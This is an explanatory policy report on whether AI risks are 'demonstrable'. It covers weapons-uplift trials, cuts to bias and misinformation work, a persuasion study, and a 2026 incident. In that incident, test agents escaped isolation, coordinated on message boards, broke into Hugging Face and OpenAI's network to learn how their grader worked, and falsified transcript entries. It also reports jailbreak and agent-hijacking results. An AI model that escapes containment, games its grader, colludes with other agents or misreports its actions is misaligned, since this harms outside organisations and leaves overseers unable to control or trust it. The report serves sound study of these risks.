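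The British government has results that suggest AI is more helpful to novices, but it has published much less about them. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship with usage. The institute's account gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had only the internet. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were keener or more able. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government promised "hard numbers" in place of speculation. The institute supplied them for the task of writing instructions, but not for laboratory work by novices.

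Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size using 2026 models. The Los Alamos pilot is older, and Hong and colleagues list it among studies with ten or fewer participants. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical tasks. That seems the fairest reading of the trials so far.

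Trials of novices also leave out trained biologists working outside their own speciality, who may matter more. They already have the hands-on skill, and they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies while doing little for the beginners in their own study. But these biologists were already closer to being able to cause harm, so even a large absolute improvement may need less help from AI. There are also far fewer of them than novices.

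### Viruses designed by AI

Peppin and colleagues considered a second danger, from AI tools trained on biological data to design new proteins or organisms. In 2024 they thought that these tools were too unreliable to pose much risk and that only states or very sophisticated users could exploit them.

Later evidence has weakened the first half of that judgement more than the second. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such tools to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs they built and tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some of the new viruses multiplied faster than the natural virus they were based on.

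A success rate of about 6% is enough when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs. But specialists did the work, using a small, well-understood virus and plenty of existing data. The result is evidence that AI can help experts design something new that works. It doesn't show that a beginner could do so, or that the same approach would succeed with a virus that infects people.

### The thinner evidence on chemistry

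The trials with human participants that have shaped the debate, including the British one on writing instructions, were about biology. None of them measured whether AI helps a novice with a chemical weapon. Officials and researchers often use "chemical and biological" as a single phrase, which can make the evidence for biology seem to cover both.

Biological and chemical weapons also differ physically. A pathogen can spread between people, so a small amount may be enough to start an epidemic. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and disperse more of it. Better advice might reduce the attacker's mistakes, but it would not remove the need for more material.

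Researchers do have test scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. Human experts scored 43.3%, and every leading model scored significantly higher. Most of the models also failed to refuse many openly dangerous chemical questions, which reflects their safeguards more than their ability.

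Models that anyone can download also contain this knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores of 64.6% to 76.5% for four of them on 408 chemistry questions of the same general type. All four scored higher on the matching biology questions, from 78.1% to 86.4%. The two sets may not be equally difficult, so the gap does not prove that the models are weaker in chemistry.

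The newest evidence is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026 under a partnership with the renamed American institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests had often used openly harmful requests, whereas Scale wanted realistic questions that either an honest chemist or a dangerous one might ask.

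Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that this willingness to answer surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not.

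Sehwag described the purpose partly in terms of how much uplift a novice could get. The results that FedScoop reports do not measure that, because they give models' scores with no comparison group of people using the internet and no score for human experts. A model that scores 67% also gets about a third of the questions wrong, and the biology trial suggests how much a confident wrong answer can damage a beginner's work.

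The finding on refusals is also hard to interpret, because Scale chose questions with legitimate uses, and a model that refused them all would be useless to most people asking them. Scale has shown that models' refusals do not match its experts' judgments of risk and benefit, but not that the models' answers would help anyone make a weapon.

DualChem has one advantage over many older tests because Scale keeps its questions private. Developers cannot train their models on them, so a high score is more likely to reflect real knowledge. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's government relations, said officials chose chemistry when the company asked which subject to start with.

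### How far the evidence justifies "demonstrable"

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In 2026 the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that the model scored no higher on biology and chemistry tests than similarly capable models that people could already download.

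The companies that tightened their safeguards did so because they could not rule out the risk. This is a precautionary standard, and it is much easier to meet than demonstration. It may well be the right standard for a company deciding whether to add a filter, but Lutnick made a stronger claim when he called the risk "demonstrable", which means that it can be shown to exist.

Biological weapons clearly meet two of the five possible meanings of "demonstrable", measured capability and precedent. They fail the strictest, which requires harm already traced to AI. Whether AI provides uplift now depends on the task. It makes novices much better at biology on a computer, but the results of the best trial of laboratory work are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a substantial gain.

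The risks from these weapons are partly demonstrable in the last sense, that an accepted test can refute the claim. Hong and colleagues ran a test whose result could have gone against either side, and a larger trial with current models could settle much more. But no responsible researcher can test the whole chain, so some of the sceptics' doubts will remain.

Chemical weapons also have a precedent. They meet the capability meaning only for knowledge, and no published studies show that they meet the uplift meaning, though this lack of studies doesn't show that AI fails to help. A trial like the one in Boston could use harmless chemistry, as Active Site used harmless biology. Until someone runs one, public tests will measure what models know and how readily they answer, which is only part of the claim that AI makes a chemical attack easier.

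When Lutnick published his list on 3 June 2025, the public evidence of uplift was mixed. The RAND and OpenAI studies had found no statistically significant effect. Anthropic had since run its own trials of novices with two newer models, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that the result contributed to a stricter safety rating for Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. Active Site's trial had not started, and the British institute and Zhang and colleagues published their own comparisons months later. The department could therefore have cited some evidence of uplift for biological weapons, but it came from a company testing its own models and did not cover chemical weapons. In February, Kyle had more cautiously called both kinds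 of weapon emerging risks.

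## The objection that bias and misinformation are already documented harms

The US Commerce Department counted chemical weapons as a demonstrable risk, although no published study had measured whether AI helps a novice make one. In the same year, both governments cut back work on bias, where researchers had already measured harm, and the White House tried to remove the topic of misinformation from federal guidance. Critics saw this as the reverse of evidence-based policy. Their argument is strong on bias. Harm from misinformation is harder to establish, because its effects are difficult to trace and somebody has to decide what is false.

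### What the governments cut

The first American cut came in March 2025, three months before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Early that month, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the institute's consortium of outside researchers and companies. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED article also published by EMEA Tribune. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus* reports that the previous agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, including discrimination by gender and race.

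NIST also dropped two technical tasks, developing tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and "labeling synthetic content". Provenance tools record where a picture or recording came from, and labels mark it as machine-made. Neither requires an official to decide whether the content is true. These tasks were a strange choice to cut if the aim was to concentrate on proven harms, since in Munich Peter Kyle had named deepfake fraud as a present harm.

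The agreement set out what NIST wanted from its partners, so it is evidence of priorities rather than of a ban. Some of the work returned in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which included safeguards against deepfakes. In 2026 NIST renamed the consortium and said it would focus on AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

The Action Plan was blunter than the agreement. It directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The quotation is from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policy documents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative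 AI does discuss them, and the drafters may have had that document in mind.

Britain clearly excluded bias, in the single phrase "bias or freedom of speech". Fortune reported that the institute would also stop working on AI-fuelled disinformation, but the government did not say so in its press release.

### Errors that anyone can count

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to a gap in policy, because he doubted that the British government had another plan for these harms. Critics also have a scientific objection. Kyle had said that his institute's scientists were not there to decide what counts as bias, but much bias can be measured. Once a tester has chosen two groups of people and an outcome, the difference in a model's error rates between the groups is as measurable as its score on a chemistry test.

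NIST itself produced one of the best examples in December 2019, during President Trump's first term. It tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs from government databases. In one test, which involved checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate, so a buyer could use the results to choose a better product.

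In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, and held him for about 30 hours after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage of a shoplifter. A single arrest can't prove that the software's unequal error rate across races was to blame, because it makes false matches for white people too, and the police should have checked the match. But the steps from the false match to his detention are few and well documented, and nobody has publicly traced a chemical attack to a chatbot in the same way.

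Unequal treatment can also arise when software works as its makers intended. In 2019 a team led by Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Science* on an algorithm that American hospitals used for choosing patients to receive extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm ranked them as healthier. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The cost predictions were fairly accurate for both groups, but the fault lay in using cost to measure need, which the team found by comparing patients' scores with their medical records.

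A defender of the narrow remit can fairly answer that both systems did a single task, while the two institutes test general-purpose models. NIST has a separate programme for face recognition, and a national security laboratory is not the natural place to check hospital software. The evidence on general-purpose models is newer and somewhat thinner. It includes the CV-ranking experiment that the British government's own grant scheme funded, and the British institute's test of career advice for richer and poorer teenagers. Both were simulations, so nobody lost a job or a university place. Like the virology scores, they show how models behave in tests, and developers may have changed the models since.

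Even so, bias in a simulation is closer to ordinary use than a simulated attack is. An employer ranking CVs with a chatbot needs no laboratory, materials or criminal intent, and may never learn that the ranking was skewed.

### AI that out-argues experts

The British institute continued to study influence over opinion after it changed its name. The largest recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Five of its eight authors work at the institute, including Christopher Summerfield, who led the institute's research on societal impacts under the old name.

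In the experiments on attitudes, participants first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI model or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which usually lasted about 14 minutes, and they rated the position again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had considerable help. The best won prizes of up to £1,000, and the competitive debaters could choose the topics and research them beforehand. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

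| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

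Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

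Across the study's 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Thirteen group averages can't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but the results give little reason to trust audiences to filter out the false ones.

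Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked with the AI donated an average of 21.3 pence more, and people who talked with a canvasser donated 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The study doesn't show that such effects would change an election. When the researchers retested participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on a new decision about donating had also vanished. The participants had agreed to take part in paid surveys, whereas a campaign can't easily get a voter to sit through a 14-minute argument with an AI. The study is strong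 evidence of a capability, and of uplift over skilled humans, which makes it better evidence of its kind than anything published on chemical weapons, but it isn't evidence that AI-written falsehoods have already done harm on a large scale.

It also shows how much research the British exclusion still allowed. To compare accurate with inaccurate claims, someone had to check whether statements about British policy were true, which is close to the judgment ministers seemed to want scientists to avoid. The institute's researchers could do this because they were studying persuasion in general, not telling a company which opinions its model should express.

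### Propaganda as a security risk

Misinformation returned to US policy under the name "malign foreign influence." Lutnick's June 2025 statement gave CAISI the task of assessing such influence from adversaries' AI systems, and NIST has kept the phrase in the renamed center's remit. A falsehood from a Chinese model therefore fell within the center's national security work a month before the White House asked NIST to remove "misinformation" from its risk framework.

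Bias also returned to US policy on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, when Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke" AI. The order bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, according to Michigan Public (2025). It lists diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as examples of such bias and calls them an existential threat to reliable AI. Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". In March, NIST had deleted "AI fairness" from its partner agreement.

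CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, is the most revealing case because the government did measure political content. Under the Action Plan, CAISI had to test Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Staff used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

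Much of the evaluation measured capability, cost and security rather than opinion. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model performed similarly for 35% less money. Under a common "jailbreaking" technique, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether planted malicious instructions would divert AI agents from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to be diverted than those running on American models, and some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details in the simulation.

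For the political part, CAISI asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. It then checked the answers against a list of party narratives it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

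That ratio comes from fairly small percentages. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with the misleading narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. An American using V3.1 in English would have encountered those narratives only slightly more often than with an American model.

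CAISI found a wider gap between languages in its next test of this kind, on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then and warned readers not to compare these scores with the earlier ones.

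The DeepSeek results warrant some caution because CAISI called them preliminary, as MeriTalk reported, and the evaluation's sponsor wanted a particular answer. In the press release, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the center has since published findings that fit that message less well. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found that the newer Chinese model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation reports no scores for censorship or party narratives.

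Outside researchers can do this work too. Three months before CAISI's release, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described a test that put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model, each in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. Huang, Lin and colleagues scored the 7,200 answers for state propaganda and hostility to the United States. Such a test requires no secret knowledge, so the usual argument for having a government laboratory test for nerve agents doesn't explain why CAISI should test for propaganda.

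The focus on adversaries' systems may also be too narrow even for its own purpose. Fortune (2026) reports on research, including a paper in *Nature*, suggesting that Chinese state media in training data may affect American models as well. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models, but did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated any American company's model. CAISI could investigate this with its existing questions, which it has already run on American models for comparison.

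### Who should judge speech

Defenders of the exclusions can accept nearly all of this evidence, because their argument is about who should judge speech, not whether bad speech does harm. The Action Plan itself gives this reason, saying that government policy must not interfere with free expression in AI systems. An official who scores models for misinformation needs a list of false statements, and some of those statements will turn out to be true or unsettled. In early 2021 Facebook was removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, but it stopped that May because the question had become open. A government list would carry more weight than a private company's, and the next administration would inherit it.

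This is a good reason for caution about misinformation, and the Hackenburg study doesn't refute it. If audiences can't tell true claims from false ones, whoever holds the list has more power over them. There are also other possible judges. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports that its Claude model scores 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, though having a company grade its own model isn't ideal either.

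The American government did not follow the principle consistently, however. CAISI's list of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives is a list of false statements drawn up by officials. A defender can reply that the party has no claim to free speech under American law and that the test restricts nobody. Both points are fair, but the second would also apply to a voluntary test of American models for domestic falsehoods.

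The "woke AI" order is harder to defend on these grounds. It requires agencies to decide whether a chatbot is partisan, and a company can lose government business as a result. The administration can say that it is acting as a customer and may choose what it buys. But a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public has an incentive to change it for both, which is the kind of indirect pressure on speech that Lutnick complained about.

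The reply about speech doesn't cover unequal error rates. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and so is the number of chronic illnesses a patient has. A model that ranks the same CV lower under a different name treats applicants differently, regardless of anyone's politics. Career advice falls in between, because advice is speech and people may disagree about whether it should vary with a family's income. But a tester can still report the size of that gap without saying how big it should be.

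Kyle excluded "bias" and "freedom of speech" together, but his argument about scientists and politicians applies to only part of that exclusion. He could have kept the institute out of disputes over political opinion while letting it test whether models make more mistakes about some people than others. NIST could have done the same in March 2025 by adding its request on ideological bias and keeping the work on discrimination.

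## The objection that loss of control cannot wait for proof

People who fear losing control of AI accept that nobody can show the worst outcome today, but they object that a government that insists on proof first will act too late. Critics of the cuts to work on bias, by contrast, complain that the two governments set aside a risk that already has plenty of evidence behind it. The objection about loss of control applies mainly to the United States, where the Commerce Department dropped "system autonomy" from its list in June 2025. Britain kept the subject, and Kyle told the Munich conference that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

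### What waiting for proof would mean

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that people can lose control of AI in the weak sense. An example would be an agent breaking into a stranger's computer without being told to, even if an engineer switched it off a minute later.

The argument about proof concerns loss of control in the strong sense, in which people cannot regain it. A government that acts only after a disaster has happened once can still prevent later ones, unless the first leaves nobody able to respond. Waiting for the first AI-assisted nerve agent attack would be callous, but officials could still act before the second. Complete proof that people can permanently lose control of AI would come only after they had lost it, when officials could no longer act to regain it.

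This is a good argument against counting a risk as demonstrable only after the full disaster has happened. But few officials would defend such a rule for any risk. People accept that a full nuclear war is possible, for example, even though none has happened. The Commerce Department did not say it was applying this rule.

The argument also assumes that the first uncontrollable system would be powerful enough to prevent a response. A model copy that nobody could find or delete, running on hijacked computers, would be beyond control in the strong sense but might do only modest damage. Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in 2008, was still on many machines a decade later, yet most people have never heard of it. A government could learn from an AI equivalent and have time to act. People disagree about how likely the first case is to be that mild.

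### Evidence short of a disaster

Sceptics reply that this reasoning could justify acting on any imaginable danger, provided it is severe and irreversible enough. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, a few people sued to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They too could have argued that complete proof would come only once the disaster had happened.

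Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider could produce, have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. This gave physicists a better answer than pointing out that no black hole had swallowed the Earth so far. They could settle whether the collider would cause a catastrophe without waiting for one.

Advanced AI has no such record, so the evidence has to come from the steps that a strong loss of control would involve. A system would need certain abilities, such as copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, and would have to use them without anyone asking it to. The people responsible would have to miss what was happening, or try to stop it and fail. Researchers can test or observe each of these steps without a catastrophe, which isn't possible with a purely imagined danger. The case for alarm would be weaker if agents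 reliably stopped when told to, or if staff caught every escape within minutes.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, is one attempt to specify such evidence. It separates indicators, which are patterns that would be worrying if observed, from indications, which are documented cases of those patterns. Its warning levels run from 0, where AI systems operate normally, to 5, where the means of controlling them have fundamentally broken down. Agreeing on such a scale beforehand makes it harder to treat every mishap as confirmation of the risk. But a numbered scale can also suggest, without separate evidence, that incidents at the low levels lead towards level 5.

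### Self-replication tests in 2025

Copying matters because a system that can run only on its developer's computers stops when the developer turns them off. The UK AI Security Institute has tested some of the abilities that copying would require. In its December 2025 trends report, it said that leading models' success rate on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in real-world conditions.

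The institute had published earlier results in April 2025, about six weeks before Lutnick's statement. Models could already rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks or keep a copy running for long.

A 60% success rate on separate tasks is compatible with very different chances of a complete escape. If an escape took five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, a model with one attempt at each step would escape about 8% of the time. With three attempts at each, the chance per step would rise to about 94% and the chance of escape to about 72%, though much would depend on whether anyone noticed the failed attempts. The number of steps is invented and real attempts would not be independent, but the example shows how high scores can be consistent with the institute's caution.

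The testers had also asked the models to try, so these results, like the virology scores, are evidence of ability. They don't establish whether a model would do such a thing unprompted.

In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises to test how people would respond to an imaginary loss-of-control emergency at a leading AI developer. It concluded that arrangements for monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Such exercises can expose a missing phone number or a slow decision, but they reveal little about how a real AI system would behave, because the organisers script its actions.

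### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally provided much stronger evidence when hundreds of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. On the same day, two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It concentrated on the week of the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account.

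| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage in an internal software store; the security team investigates and later rebuilds the store, which also wipes the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
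| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and staff connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect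 on its customers' data.

Both accounts trace the attack to cheating. The test had 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents had soon found a way to work out the answers, but their recorded reasoning shows they expected an automated marker to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents' interest in Hugging Face came from wanting to know how the marker worked. OpenAI's version of the marker did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the effort.

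OpenAI also found causes in its own training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and passed messages they were not supposed to. Training rewarded some of the probing, which may have made it more likely later. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and most of them joined anyway. One paused to consider whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

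Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries that misrepresented what an agent had done. The ones they found were small, obvious attempts aimed at the automated marker, not human readers. But people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts, and the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

Their investigation has other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to use copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied the computing credits and could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark this in the text.

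On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package produced by one of the models had run on 15 systems. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* attributes these breaches to test environments left connected to the internet. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the agents found their own way out. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count had reached four by the end of September.

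OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that month and announced a new system for disclosing them (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). According to the journalist Eoin Higgins, some of OpenAI's agents had reached Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their assigned tasks (*There are no “rogue” AI agents*, 2026).

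### Rogue agents or poor engineering

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, instead blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the break-in. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful its models are. Lawfare similarly objected that OpenAI had described the incident as something other than negligence or a badly configured test.

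Khlaaf has good evidence on prevention, much of it from OpenAI. The company already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but it was not running the software on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

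The incident still counts as loss of control in the weak sense, which does not require the kind of autonomy or intent that Khlaaf denies. A lorry whose brakes have failed is out of control in this sense, though it has no intentions. OpenAI had told the agents to use one specified route for each task and had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they went elsewhere. Higgins argues that "rogue" is the wrong word because OpenAI doesn't appear to have restricted its agents from reaching outside servers. That may be right about the government databases, which are his subject, but it would be wrong about Hugging Face. Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify, because an agent in an environment left online by mistake may have had no barrier to get round.

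Weak isolation let the agents get out, and training that rewarded cheating helps to explain why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

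A rough calculation gives some support to that doubt. If one agent in 20 would break the rules without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten rule-breakers among 20,000 agents, and it took only one to start the main message board at OpenAI. Monitoring might well catch those ten. But a company that runs agents on this scale needs safeguards that almost never fail, which is more demanding than the word "basic" suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for failures that arise from the way the parts of a complicated system interact. Such failures can involve both careless engineers and badly behaved agents.

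The incidents are much weaker evidence about the strong sense. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion on its own systems, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alert went off. The attack had already faded by then. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents needed OpenAI's computers to keep running, a dependence that self-replication would remove.

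OpenAI described "real loss of control" as something that growing capabilities could allow, which implies that it had not yet happened. But in the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI, the agents took over part of their developer's network. They had also rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

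The record is mixed for the sceptics too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions", and they expected companies to notice dangerous behaviour early. OpenAI's staff noticed some of it in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise its significance. OpenAI's remedies, such as monitoring more tests and setting clearer rules about who can stop one, are not drastic, but the company adopted them only after the break-in.

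The sceptics had asked for evidence short of a catastrophe, and some now exists. OpenAI says that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", which is very close to what President Biden's memorandum called system autonomy. Investigators have traced a real break-in to that ability, but nobody has publicly traced a chemical attack to help from AI. If "demonstrable" means that the harm has already happened, the word fits autonomy in this limited sense better than it fits chemical weapons, one of Lutnick's three examples.

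### What American officials now say about control

The clearest change in official American language came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Lutnick had given the same three examples, in the same order, in June 2025. In the same sentence of the accord, the companies also promised that models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

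That promise describes loss of control in the weak sense without using the phrase. It comes fourth, after the same three fields, as system autonomy did in 2024, but it is narrower than system autonomy. It would not cover an agent that misled its operators or resisted being switched off without hacking anything. The word "alignment" or the accord's general aim that the technology "behaves as intended" could cover such behaviour, but neither is as specific as the promise about hacking.

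The accord also leaves testing for autonomy to each company, whereas in 2024 Biden told a government institute to do it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. It is voluntary, although it says that turning these steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's account from the autumn, says the administration had not specified how it would monitor the companies.

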